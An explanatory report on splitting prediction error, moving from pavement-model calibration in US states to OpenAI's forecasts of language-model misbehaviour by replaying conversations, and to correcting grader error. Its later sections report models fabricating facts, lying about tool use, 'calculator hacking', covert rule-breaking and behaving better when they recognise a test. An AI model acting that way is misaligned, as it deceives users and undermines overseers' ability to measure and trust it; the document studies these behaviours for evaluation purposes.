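US road engineers have had a published method for splitting and correcting a model's error in a new setting since 2010. They use a shared program, AASHTOWare Pavement ME Design, to predict how a planned road will wear, but its national settings often fit an individual state's roads badly. The program relies mainly on engineering formulas rather than machine learning, but its users face the same problem as a hospital that buys a risk score. The *Guide for the Local Calibration of the Mechanistic-Empirical Pavement Design Guide* (2010), from the American Association of State Highway and Transportation Officials (AASHTO), names four sources of prediction error and sets out the order in which to test and correct the model.

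### How the software predicts ruts and cracks

*Use of Statistical Resampling Techniques for the Local Calibration of the Pavement Performance Prediction Models* (Brink, 2015) describes the program's two halves. The mechanistic half calculates how traffic and weather strain each layer of the road. The empirical half predicts visible damage from that strain, using formulas fitted to roads in service across North America.

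Ruts are the grooves that wheels press into a road. The program predicts the rut in each layer and adds them up. A federal study by Kargah-Ostadi, Menendez and Zhou (2018), *Using Multi-Objective Optimization to Enhance Calibration of Performance Models*, gives the formula for asphalt, which in simplified notation is

rut = β₁ × c × h × ε × T^(1.56β₂) × N^(0.479β₃)

Here h is the layer's thickness, ε is the strain that springs back after each load, T is the temperature, N is the number of loads, and c combines the constants with an adjustment for depth. In the national version, all three β factors are 1, so doubling the traffic deepens the rut by 39%. Changing β₁ multiplies every prediction by the same factor, much as a new intercept shifts all the log-odds of a risk score by the same amount. Changing β₂ or β₃ changes how strongly rut depth depends on temperature or traffic, respectively.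 The stone base and the subgrade (the soil beneath it) have their own multipliers.

To predict fatigue cracking, the program assumes that each passing axle uses up a small share of the loads the asphalt can bear. It adds these shares into a damage index, and an S-shaped curve converts the index into the percentage of the lane that has cracked. With the national coefficients of the 2018 study, an index of 1 means that half the lane has cracked. Local calibration moves or stretches this curve.

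### Four components of the scatter

Engineers judge the predictions by two numbers. The *bias* is the average of predicted minus measured damage, so it is positive when the program predicts too much damage on average. The *standard error* is the standard deviation of those differences. The mean squared error is roughly the square of the bias plus the square of the standard error.

A chapter of the AASHTO guide covers the components of the standard error: measurement error, input error, lack of fit and pure error. The table gives a way to estimate each, with invented figures for a model whose standard error is 0.10 inch (a variance of 0.0100).

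| Component | How an engineer can estimate it | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | Survey the same roads twice and compare the results | 0.0016 |
| Input error | Run the program with default inputs and again with values measured on site | 0.0025 |
| Pure error | Compare near-identical roads, then subtract the measurement error | 0.0025 |
| Lack of fit | Subtract the other three from the total | 0.0034 |

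Pure error is what this report calls irreducible noise, and lack of fit is the error that a better model could remove. Together they form the model part of the three-part identity. In the example, a model with no lack of fit would still have a standard error of 0.08 inch, so new coefficients could not halve the scatter. The subtraction is valid only if the four errors are uncorrelated, because correlated errors would add cross terms, which also had to vanish in the identity.

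The four components describe only scatter. If every gauge in a state reads 0.06 inch too deep, the standard error stays the same and the full 0.06 inch appears as bias. Removing the bias then fits the model to the faulty gauges.

### The order of work

The guide's procedure has eleven steps, and the first six prepare the data. Engineers choose how precise the inputs must be, from site measurements down to national defaults. They plan a sample that covers the state's designs, traffic and climates, which deals with the input mix before any fitting starts. Brink lists minimum sample sizes of 20 road sections for rutting and 30 for fatigue cracking, preferably with at least three surveys of each section over eight to ten years. The sample should include replicate sections, which engineers need to estimate pure error. Engineers then check the records and fill gaps by testing the roads.

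In the seventh step, they run the program with its national coefficients and test whether the bias could be due to chance. If it could not, they remove it in the eighth step. For rutting, they do this by changing β₁ and the multipliers for the base and the soil. In the ninth step, they compare the remaining standard error with that of the national calibration, which is about 0.1 inch for total rutting. They adjust β₂ and β₃ in the tenth step only if the local error is significantly larger. In the last step, they check whether the results are reasonable. The calibrated model must also have a similar bias and scatter on roads not used in the fitting.

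Auburn University's *Summary of ME Design Software Local Calibration Efforts* found that some state calibrations used fewer road sections than the recommended minimum. *Ontario's Local Calibration of the MEPDG Distress Performance Models* reports that engineers calibrated the models for rutting and for cracks that start at the bottom of the asphalt, but had trouble with other cracks because they lacked reliable observations or the national models kept changing.

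### Virginia's recalibration of 2026

Virginia adopted Pavement ME in 2018 with its own coefficients. The program's new web version changed the national coefficients and some of the formulas, so the state had to calibrate again. In *Local Calibration of AASHTOWare Pavement ME Design Coefficients for VDOT's Upgrade*, Turochy, Ahmed and Nair (2026) used 36 sections of flexible pavement (asphalt on loose stone or soil), 35 of semi-rigid pavement (asphalt on a cement-treated base) and 25 of continuously reinforced concrete. They fitted the coefficients on about 80% of the sections and held back the rest. The table shows the bias and then the standard error after the first round of fitting.

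| Damage | National coefficients | Local, fitted roads | Local, held-back roads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rutting, flexible (inches) | 0.06; 0.11 | 0.00; 0.07 | 0.02; 0.05 |
| Top-down cracking, flexible (% of lane) | 2.02; 3.36 | −0.05; 2.32 | not given; 3.27 |
| Fatigue cracking, semi-rigid (% of lane) | 16.36; 32.16 | 4.18; 15.20 | 8.76; 21.62 |
| Transverse cracking, semi-rigid (feet per mile) | −506; 1,570 | −94; 1,388 | 801; 2,033 |
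| Punchouts, reinforced concrete (per mile) | 3.58; 27.44 | 0.28; 22.81 | 0.31; 8.04 |

A punchout is a piece of concrete that breaks loose between two cracks. The national figures for punchouts already include a correction to one input. The program had predicted unrealistic crack spacings for concrete on a loose stone base, so Turochy and colleagues set the spacing there to 48 inches before changing any coefficient. This change greatly reduced the overprediction of punchouts.

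Fitting removed most of the bias on the roads used for it, but results on the held-back roads were more mixed. The remaining rutting bias of 0.02 inch is small but statistically significant. For transverse cracks, which run across the lane, the local coefficients turned an underprediction of 506 feet per mile into an overprediction of 801. That calibration would have looked successful on the fitted roads alone. Turochy and colleagues did not refine it because they had too little field data.

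Even these tests may understate the error. Twelve of the 36 flexible sections form six pairs with the same route and length but opposite directions, such as the eastbound and westbound lanes of Route 895. A random split can put one direction among the fitted roads and the other among the held-back ones, even though the two probably share their soil, weather and builder. The pairs would be more useful as near-replicates for estimating pure error. Turochy and colleagues report only the total standard error, so readers can't tell how much of the scatter better coefficients could remove.

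The predictions also track differences between roads poorly. R² is 1 when predictions and measurements lie on a straight line, and 0 when they have no linear relation. Brink counts a prediction as reasonable when R² is above 0.65. After the first round, R² on the fitted roads was 0.14 for flexible rutting and 0.01 for semi-rigid fatigue cracking, and none of the five models in the table reached 0.65. All five also failed a test of whether the line relating predicted to measured damage has a slope of 1. Four of them had about the right average on the fitted roads but the wrong spread, as with a risk score that gets only a new intercept. The fifth, for semi-rigid fatigue cracking, still predicted significantly too much damage on average.

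In a second round, Turochy and colleagues revised the coefficients for the types of damage that Virginia's asphalt designs depend on. For semi-rigid fatigue cracking, this reduced the bias on held-back roads to 0.86 and the standard error to 3.60. For flexible rutting, the final coefficients fit the roads worse than the first-round coefficients did. The bias on the fitted roads was 0.07 inch and the standard error 0.10, close to the national figures, although the set of roads had changed slightly. The researchers accepted the worse fit because they wanted the predictions to respond properly to ground strength and wanted to use the same rutting coefficients for both kinds of asphalt pavement. On the six held-back sections, the bias was only −0.01 inch.

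They also dropped several sections between the rounds. Some had designs that Virginia no longer recommends, which is a fair reason to drop them if the model is meant only for new roads. Others had "unusual distress predictions", probably because of a modelling problem. Leaving out the second group makes the model appear more accurate without improving its predictions for similar roads.

The standard error affects how thick a road the state builds. Virginia allows a rut of 0.26 inch after 15 years and requires 95% confidence that a design will stay below that limit. If the errors are normally distributed, the average predicted rut must be at least 1.645 standard errors below the limit. A standard error of 0.10 inch therefore allows an average predicted rut of about 0.10 inch, while a standard error of 0.07 inch would allow 0.14 inch and a thinner road. Turochy and colleagues expect the new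 software and coefficients to save 1 to 2 inches of pavement in some designs, worth $50,000 to $100,000 per mile. If the coefficients are wrong, this may not become clear until the road has carried years of traffic.

### Cracks sorted by assumption, and a pavement left out

Pavement ME models cracks that start at the top of the asphalt separately from cracks that start at the bottom. Virginia's surveys record only what is visible on the surface, so Turochy and colleagues assumed that low-severity fatigue cracks had started at the top, and medium- and high-severity ones at the bottom. They cite the AASHTO guide in support, but the advice they report is to combine the two types when nobody knows where the cracks began.

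If the assumption is wrong, a young crack that started at the bottom is compared with the top-down model's predictions until it widens, and then with the bottom-up model's. Each model may fit its records well and still mispredict how the road actually cracks. This is the measurement part of the error, and adjusting the coefficients can't remove it. Engineers could audit the labels by drilling cores through a random sample of cracks to see where the cracks began.

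The figures for bottom-up cracking are unclear for another reason, which is that two tables in the Virginia study conflict. In one, the first fit doubled the standard error from 1.68% to 3.37% of the lane. In the other, it cut the error from 6.01% to 1.97%.

Turochy and colleagues left jointed plain concrete, which is laid in separate slabs, out of the study because Virginia had too few suitable sites. They recommend the national coefficients for it, even though they conclude that those coefficients do not accurately predict damage on Virginia's roads. The state still has to design jointed concrete roads, but it has no local estimate of the bias or standard error for them. The improvement on asphalt is not evidence about concrete slabs, which fail in different ways.

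### Why bias and standard error are not enough

Kargah-Ostadi and colleagues followed the AASHTO procedure to calibrate the national rutting model on test roads in Florida. On new pavements, the uncalibrated model predicted ruts 0.319 inch too deep on average, with a standard error of 0.186. After calibration, the bias was −0.010 inch, which could be due to chance, and the standard error was 0.068, well within the limit, so the model met the guide's two main criteria.

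Other checks were much less favourable. R² was only 0.165. The multiplier for the stone base had fallen to 0.011, so the base contributes about 1% of the rutting it does in the national model. The calibrated model's predictions of how fast ruts deepen were off by 52% on average, and those of a similar model for resurfaced roads were off by 101%. Kargah-Ostadi and colleagues concluded that bias and standard error alone are not enough to judge a calibrated model.

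Bias and standard error can both improve without the model getting better at telling which roads will rut more. When the national model predicts ruts that are far too deep, smaller multipliers lower the average prediction and bring the predictions closer together, which can reduce the scatter. A forecast that gave every road the average measured rut depth would have no bias, and its standard error would equal the spread of the measured ruts. If that spread were below the limit, the forecast would pass, although it would be useless for choosing between two designs.

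Kargah-Ostadi and colleagues tried a search that optimizes for several goals at once. It produces a set of compromises, none of which beats another on every goal, and an engineer picks one that makes physical sense. For the new pavements, they added data from a machine that repeatedly rolls a loaded wheel over a test pavement. The chosen compromise raised the multiplier for the base to 0.138, but R² fell to 0.038 and the error in the rate of deepening rose to 79%. On resurfaced roads, a search that reduced bias and scatter together cut that error from 101% to 66%. More plausible coefficients did not guarantee better predictions, and the researchers suspect that the formulas do not account for some of the variation in road materials.

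### What carries over to AI systems

Most of the procedure would work for an AI model. A hospital can plan its sample before fitting, measure errors in its inputs and labels separately, and test the fitted model on wards or sites that supplied no data for the fit. It can also copy Virginia's practice of recalibrating when the supplier changes the underlying model. The Florida result suggests adding a test of the prediction that users act on, such as whether a patient's risk is rising, because a model can be right on average and still mispredict changes.

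Pure error is harder to estimate for many AI systems than for Pavement ME. Pavement ME describes a road by its layers, materials, traffic and climate, so engineers can find or build two roads that match closely. Two patients with dozens of recorded values, or two long pieces of text, rarely match. Without these matching cases, called replicates, an analyst can't easily tell lack of fit from noise.

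Because the formulas have a physical form, engineers can also recognize an implausible multiplier. They know that a stone base deforms under traffic, so a multiplier as low as 0.011 is a warning even when the errors look small. The individual weights of a neural network have no such physical meaning. An analyst can check whether the network's predictions move in a sensible direction when one input changes, but this covers only the changes the analyst thinks to test.

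Because the form of the equations is known, only a few coefficients also need to be estimated locally. Virginia usually changed one to three for each kind of damage, so a few dozen roads could be enough to attempt a recalibration. Refitting a model with many inputs, such as Epic's sepsis model, takes far more cases.

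## Forecasting a language model's misbehaviour before release

Virginia had to recalibrate its road software because the supplier had changed the program. Companies that run chatbots replace the underlying language model every few months, and before they release a new model to the public, they want to know how often it will misbehave. Ordinary safety tests don't measure this rate, because developers pick prompts likely to cause trouble. A model that fails on 5% of these prompts might misbehave in one real conversation in a thousand or one in a million.

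In 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published a method for estimating a new model's real failure rate before release. In *deployment simulation*, researchers replay people's conversations with the previous model and let the new model write the next reply. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on models of the GPT-5 series. Here the home setting is the simulation, the new setting is ChatGPT after the release, and the error to explain is the gap between the forecast failure rate and the real one.

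### Replaying old conversations with the new model

The researchers draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. They delete everything after each chosen message, and the new model writes the next reply in an environment that imitates ChatGPT.

An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had listed. The researchers add any new kinds to their list, write grading instructions for each and freeze them. Another language model, GPT-5 Thinking, grades the replies, and the share it flags is the forecast. After the release, the researchers use the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compare the share it flags there with the forecast.

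If the grader flags 50 of 200,000 simulated replies for harassment, the forecast is 25 per 100,000. If it later flags 280 of 700,000 real replies, the recorded rate is 40 per 100,000, which is 1.6 times the forecast.

The simulation stops after one reply, although a real user would respond and the conversation might then go differently. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

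Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, some 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 with each of three earlier models. All came from people who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. The researchers excluded business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts apply only to the remaining traffic.

They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4. Eleven concern harmful content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. The other nine include inventing facts, lying about tools, and *calculator hacking*, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1. The audit would have found it before that model's release, but it is the only new misbehaviour the audit could be tested on.

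### How close the forecasts came

Across 60 pairs of category and release, the forecast and recorded rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so if the real rate were 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7 per 100,000.

The correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because some kinds of misbehaviour are far more common than others in every model. The published rates for GPT-5.4 have a correlation of 0.88 with the simulation's forecasts and 0.87 with the rates of GPT-5.2, the model before it, so assuming that nothing would change does almost as well on this measure.

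Predicting whether a rate will rise or fall is harder. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The comparison covered nine categories of harmful content over three releases, for a total of 27 changes in rate. Thirteen of these were by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly for 12 of the 13 (92%), and Challenging Prompts for 7 (54%).

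The whole gap comes from five cases. Three of them concern extremism, where no model failed any of the challenging prompts, so those prompts could not show a change. With the smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the prompts in 16.

The researchers had also registered the hypothesis that the simulation would beat the assumption of no change. They scored each forecast by how improbable it made the recorded count. If the forecast is p and the grader flags K of N real replies, the penalty is

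−(K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)) / N

The hypothesis failed. The simulation had the lower penalty in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average penalty was higher. The table shows some of the rates per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, recorded | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
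| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Common misbehaviours account for most of the average penalty. The simulation correctly predicted the jump in lies about tools but predicted far too few fabricated facts, and these two results almost cancel in the average. Most of the remaining deficit comes from calculator hacking.

The simulation came closer to the real rate than the no-change assumption did in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where it changed less. Developers can't use this to decide when to trust the simulation, because nobody knows the size of the change until after release.

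Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. After the release they made the simulation more realistic, and they registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before they first looked at the recorded rates. They then found two mistakes in their comparison figures, both of which had made the simulation look better. One was in the estimates from the challenging prompts, and the other was a copying error that gave GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7. In this table, a small p-value favours the simulation.

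| Forecasts | Against no change | Against challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|
| March, before the release | Worse (p = 0.64) | Better (p = 0.13) |
| April, after the release but before seeing the outcomes | Better (p = 0.20) | Better (p = 0.006) |
| Final, after corrections | Worse (p = 0.66) | Better (p = 0.047) |

The forecasts made before the release did not convincingly beat either rival. Williams and colleagues disclose all this and say the final comparison with the challenging prompts does not count as confirmation. In its announcement, OpenAI calls the GPT-5.4 forecasts pre-registered without mentioning the revision.

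### Changed conversations and an unrealistic environment

A forecast can miss for two reasons besides chance. People may talk to the new model about different things than they did to the old one, or the simulated environment may differ from the real ChatGPT. After the release, the researchers can separate these by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Let F be the original forecast, S the rate in this second simulation and R the recorded rate. F and S come from the same environment but different conversations. S and R come from the same population of conversations but different environments. Therefore

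ln(F/R) = ln(F/S) + ln(S/R)

The first term on the right is the conversation error, and the second is the environment error. They always add up exactly, because S cancels. Williams and colleagues instead report each error as the larger rate divided by the smaller, which is easier to read but hides the direction. These factors don't add up, and they multiply correctly only when both errors point the same way. Two invented cases show the difference:

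| | R | S | F | Conversation error (log; factor) | Environment error (log; factor) | Total (log; factor) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same direction | 40 | 20 | 10 | −0.69; 2 | −0.69; 2 | −1.39; 4 |
| Opposite directions | 40 | 20 | 40 | +0.69; 2 | −0.69; 2 | 0; 1 |

In the second case, the forecast is perfect even though both errors are large. If an engineer then repaired only the environment, the next forecast would be twice the real rate.

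The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was on calculator hacking, with a forecast of 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations and a recorded rate of 35.2. The forecast was too low by a factor of 21, while the no-change assumption was off by a factor of 3. Chance can't explain the forecast's error, because 200,000 replayed conversations would contain about 70 cases at the recorded rate and about three at the forecast rate.

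Williams and colleagues estimate that in a perfect environment their largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. Changed conversations can therefore explain at most a factor of about 2.5 of the miss, so the environment alone must have lowered the rate of calculator hacking by a factor of at least 8. If the conversation error was in the opposite direction, the environment error could be as large as a factor of 50.

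They suspect that the main cause was running the model on different software from the software that runs ChatGPT, and they have since fixed this. Tools remain a harder problem. A model working as a programming agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, reading files, changing them and sending requests over a network. The researchers can't let an unreleased model act on live systems, since it might do the damage they want to forecast.

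The researchers had another language model invent the tools' responses, and tested this on about 120,000 programming tasks from OpenAI's own staff. A third model saw a real and a simulated continuation and had to pick the real one. At first it chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, after the researchers gave the simulator the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A better judge might still see a difference, so comparing misbehaviour rates is a stronger check. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own tasks, its misbehaviour rates were similar to the real ones.

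In the terms of the earlier cases, changed conversations are a changed input mix, and unrealistic tool responses are input error. The split does not show the measurement part of the error. If the grader misses half of all misbehaviour, F, S and R fall by half and every log error stays the same. A forecast can then match the recorded rate and still be half the true rate. The section on automated graders covers how to correct such mistakes.

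Grading errors that differ between models affect comparisons. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety report for the next model, reports an apparent rise in fabricated facts. OpenAI suspects that removing personal details from the conversations caused false alarms, possibly more for one model than for the other.

### Correcting forecasts with recorded rates

After each release the developer knows the recorded rates and could use them to recalibrate the next forecast. Williams and colleagues did this for the challenging prompts, so that they could compare rates as well as directions. For each category they fitted

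ln(recorded rate) = α × ln(failure rate on the prompts) + β

to three earlier models and then entered GPT-5.4's result. This resembles an intercept and slope update for a risk score, but with only three data points for two numbers. For violent wrongdoing the slope α comes out at about −0.6, so the formula predicts less misbehaviour from a model that fails more prompts. For non-violent wrongdoing GPT-5.4 failed none of the prompts, and the formula predicted 0.7 cases per 100,000 instead of the recorded 11.4. The fitted line still beat the simulation in three of the nine categories, including harassment.

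Failure rates on hard tests and in the field can also move in different directions. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a safety report from August, the failure rate for self-harm in simulated chats with adversarial users rose from 3.3% for the previous ChatGPT model to 9.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI saw no increase in its online experiments and said it would investigate the disparity. A formula fitted to earlier releases would have wrongly predicted a rise in field failures from the test result.

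Deployment simulation seems to need recalibration as well. Williams and colleagues believe it has a fixed bias, which matters most when the real rate barely changes. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were too low in 12 of 20 categories, and their geometric mean was about a third below that of the recorded rates. The simplest correction is to multiply every forecast by the same number, as a new intercept multiplies every patient's odds. But even the best multiplier, chosen with hindsight, would remove only a fifth of the mean squared log error, because the forecasts for different categories are wrong by different amounts and in different directions.

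A separate multiplier for each category would work if each category's error stayed the same from one release to the next. The published rates allow a rough test. This table shows the forecast divided by the recorded rate.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Hate | 0.53 | 1.55 | 0.64 |
| Sexual content | 1.23 | 0.43 | 0.84 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 0.73 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
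| Self-harm | 1.13 | 0.26 | 1.49 |

Of the nine categories of harmful content in this comparison, only harassment had a stable forecast error from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4. If the researchers had corrected GPT-5.4's forecasts by the errors for GPT-5.2, the harassment forecast would have improved from 36.5 to 70, against a recorded 63.4. The other eight forecasts would all have become worse. The forecast for violent wrongdoing, which was exactly right at 15.9, would have risen to 64. Some of this instability is chance, since the self-harm forecast for GPT-5.2 corresponds to only two or three replies.

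A correction might be worth trying for harassment. OpenAI forecast a rate of 56 per 100,000 conversation turns for GPT-5.5, but the earlier errors suggest a real rate of about 100, assuming the changes to the simulation did not fix the fault. OpenAI also expects users to see lower rates than it forecast, because the forecasts leave out the other safeguards around the model.

The developer can also estimate the environment error before the release by replaying the old model's recorded conversations with the old model itself. Suppose the old model's recorded harassment rate is 50 per 100,000, but its replay gives only 30. If the new model's replay gives 36, the corrected forecast is 36 × 50/30 = 60 per 100,000. OpenAI ran such a replay for GPT-5.4 before it released GPT-5.5 and found that the estimates were sometimes significantly biased. The correction assumes that the environment's faults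 affect both models equally. If the new model relies more on a badly simulated tool, this assumption fails, and the corrected forecast could be worse than the uncorrected one.

If a simulation biases two models' misbehaviour rates in the same way, comparing the models is more trustworthy than relying on either rate alone, because the shared bias cancels. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* describes such a comparison on more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal programming tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra set off about half as many high-severity flags as GPT-5.6 Sol.

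Recalibration is even harder when the failures are too rare to appear in a test. OpenAI does not expect its simulation to measure anything rarer than one message in 200,000, and the section on safety claims covers bounds for such failures. An alternative method scores how close the model comes to failing on each test prompt, fits a line to the highest scores and extends it to rarer prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, split the error of this forecast into random noise, error from a curve in the real trend, and error from rare kinds of prompt missing from the test set. On real prompts marked as toxic, the forecast of the highest risk was too low for all eleven language models they tried.

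If a model's scores on common prompts carry little information about its scores on rare ones, correcting the line cannot add that information. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore retrained the model to make its worst failures easier to forecast. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, retraining cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, while recalibrating the forecast cut it by a factor of less than 6.

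### When a model recognises the test

Language models can often distinguish tests from real conversations, and they may behave better in tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the conversations it classifies as real and 0.1% of those it classifies as tests. If it recognises 99% of test prompts, its failure rate in testing will be 0.11%. If it misclassifies 5% of real conversations as tests, its failure rate in use will be 0.96%, almost nine times as high. Adding more test prompts won't reduce this difference, and a multiplier that corrects for it in one model will be wrong for a successor that is better at recognising tests.

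OpenAI trained its o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules, and reported that the rate of these actions in tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. It warned that part of the drop might have come from the model getting better at recognising tests.

Williams and colleagues measured how recognisable their simulation is by showing finished conversations to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asking whether each was real or a test. The model classed 98.9% to 100% of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. Traditional tests were often recognisable from their format, for example when a prompt looked like an exam question. The real conversations it mistook for tests mostly involved people who were trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments.

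Two other measures were based on what the model wrote in its reasoning. The first was how often GPT-5.2 stated that it was being tested, which it did in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases in alignment tests and in 0.018% of real conversations. The second was how often it reasoned about the people or systems overseeing it, which it did in 62% to 76% of cases in those tests and in 0.12% of real conversations. On all three measures, the simulation's rate was within a factor of 2.6 of the real one.

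These results make test recognition an unlikely explanation for the simulation's large misses, but they don't measure how much misbehaviour test recognition hides. A model that can spot a test when asked may not consider whether it is being tested while answering. The other two measures depend on the model writing down its suspicions, which later models may not do.

The simulated environment can also affect whether the model suspects a test. In a forum discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, one commenter says that models tend to suspect a test when a tool returns an error or a file has changed unexpectedly, in real use as well as in simulation. Williams and colleagues add that unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehaviour. A simulation in which tools fail too rarely could therefore make the model less suspicious and better behaved than it is in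 real use.

### Old conversations and public ones

The conversations the researchers replay become outdated. The GPT-5.4 forecast used conversations from 11 December to 31 January, while the recorded rates came from 12 to 26 March. Williams and colleagues found that a typical misbehaviour rate varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, although the largest changes came with new models. Changes OpenAI made to ChatGPT's instructions probably caused some of the weekly variation. The researchers now think they should have used only the most recent conversations.

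Thomas, Block and Goldblum (October 2026) found evidence for this in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*. They ran 19 open models on 12 sets of dated questions and tasks, such as classifying patents or answering questions about the news, and used each model's accuracy on material from one period to predict its accuracy on later material. The prediction error grew steadily with the age of the test material, and very large errors grew the most.

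Test scores usually pool questions from all dates. Thomas and colleagues found that using only the latest year's score, instead of the average of all past years, cut the mean error by about a third. The reduction was about a fifth with monthly scores and 45.1% on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. Methods that also extrapolate the trend did even better on the monthly scores. The direction of the trend depends on the task. As the material got newer, two GPT-5.6 models did worse at predicting scientific citations but better at answering questions about news.

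Thomas and colleagues studied accuracy, so their figures don't measure how fast a misbehaviour forecast goes out of date. A short window also contains few cases of rare misbehaviour. At 5 cases per 100,000, a sample of 200,000 conversations spread over seven weeks contains about ten cases, but only one or two from the final week. OpenAI has enough traffic to draw the whole sample from that week. A smaller company may have to accept older conversations or a less precise forecast.

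Outside auditors have no access to recent private conversations, but they could use WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Testing forecasts on WildChat also shows how a large change in the input mix affects them. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of its conversations with three models. The WildChat forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. They correctly predicted which of two models would do better in 63.9% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing.

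*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five models. The forecasts had a correlation of 0.65 with the recorded rates, and 95% of them were within a factor of about 11 of those rates. Hiding the models' private reasoning from the grader, as OpenAI hides it from outsiders, raised the average error for misaligned behaviour only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but the error roughly tripled for replies that conceal uncertainty.

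WildChat conversations are short, and few resemble the work people now give to agents. They still revealed GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at close to its real rate, but across the six categories most closely tied to agent work, including calculator hacking, the errors were about 37 times as large as in the other categories. An auditor could use WildChat for a first comparison of ordinary chatbots, but would need newer conversations involving tools to estimate how often an agent misbehaves.

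## Automated graders and the measurement part of error

In deployment simulation, one language model reads another's replies and flags the failures. Most counts of model misbehaviour are now made this way. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, or NAAIMES (2026), gives two reasons for automated grading in its best-practice document: it can handle many replies, and it applies the same standard to different models.

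The first reason is decisive for rare failures. OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's replies would comply with its harassment policy, which leaves about 47 violations per 100,000 replies. Someone who read one reply a minute would need about 36 hours to find one violation, and almost two working years to find 100. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) points out that safety judgements have no single correct answer to check against, so a simple program can't count violations either.

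A grader can miss a real failure or raise a false alarm. Its *sensitivity* is the share of real failures it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of acceptable replies it leaves unflagged. Missed failures lower the failure count and false alarms raise it, but neither changes how the graded model behaves, so both belong to the measurement part of the error. When failures are rare, nearly all replies are acceptable, so even a small false-alarm rate can produce more false flags than correct ones.

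### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Let θ be the true failure rate and p the apparent rate, which is the share of replies the grader flags. The flags consist of the failures it catches and its false alarms:

p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms that contain θ gives

p = θ × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

and solving for θ gives

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

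Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. Suppose a grader with 80% sensitivity flags 2% of 100,000 replies. If its specificity is 99%, the true failure rate is 0.01/0.79 = 1.27%. If its specificity is 98.5%, the rate is 0.005/0.785 = 0.64%. The table shows how both failure rates can produce the same 2,000 flags.

| | Specificity 99% | Specificity 98.5% |
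|---|---|---|
| True failures | 1,266 | 637 |
| Failures the grader catches | 1,013 | 510 |
| Failures it misses | 253 | 127 |
| False alarms | 987 | 1,490 |
| Total flags | 2,000 | 2,000 |

A half-point drop in specificity halves the corrected rate. Sensitivity matters much less. If it were 70% instead of 80%, the corrected rate would rise only from 1.27% to 1.45%. With a specificity of 98%, false alarms would explain all the flags and the corrected rate would be zero. With a lower specificity it would be negative, which would suggest that the assumed specificity is wrong or that chance has distorted the count.

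The formula also fails when the grader flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a grader for agents that handle customers' transactions. The grader caught only about a fifth of the known kinds of defect. In one batch it raised no flags, so there was nothing to correct. If such a grader flagged one case in ten, the true defect rate would be between 29% and 56%. The study offers this range only as an order of magnitude, because it measured sensitivity on patterns of defects but counted flags on single turns of conversation.

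Developers have to estimate sensitivity and specificity from replies that people have also labelled. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance of the corrected rate. With Se for sensitivity and Sp for specificity, it is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + θ² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

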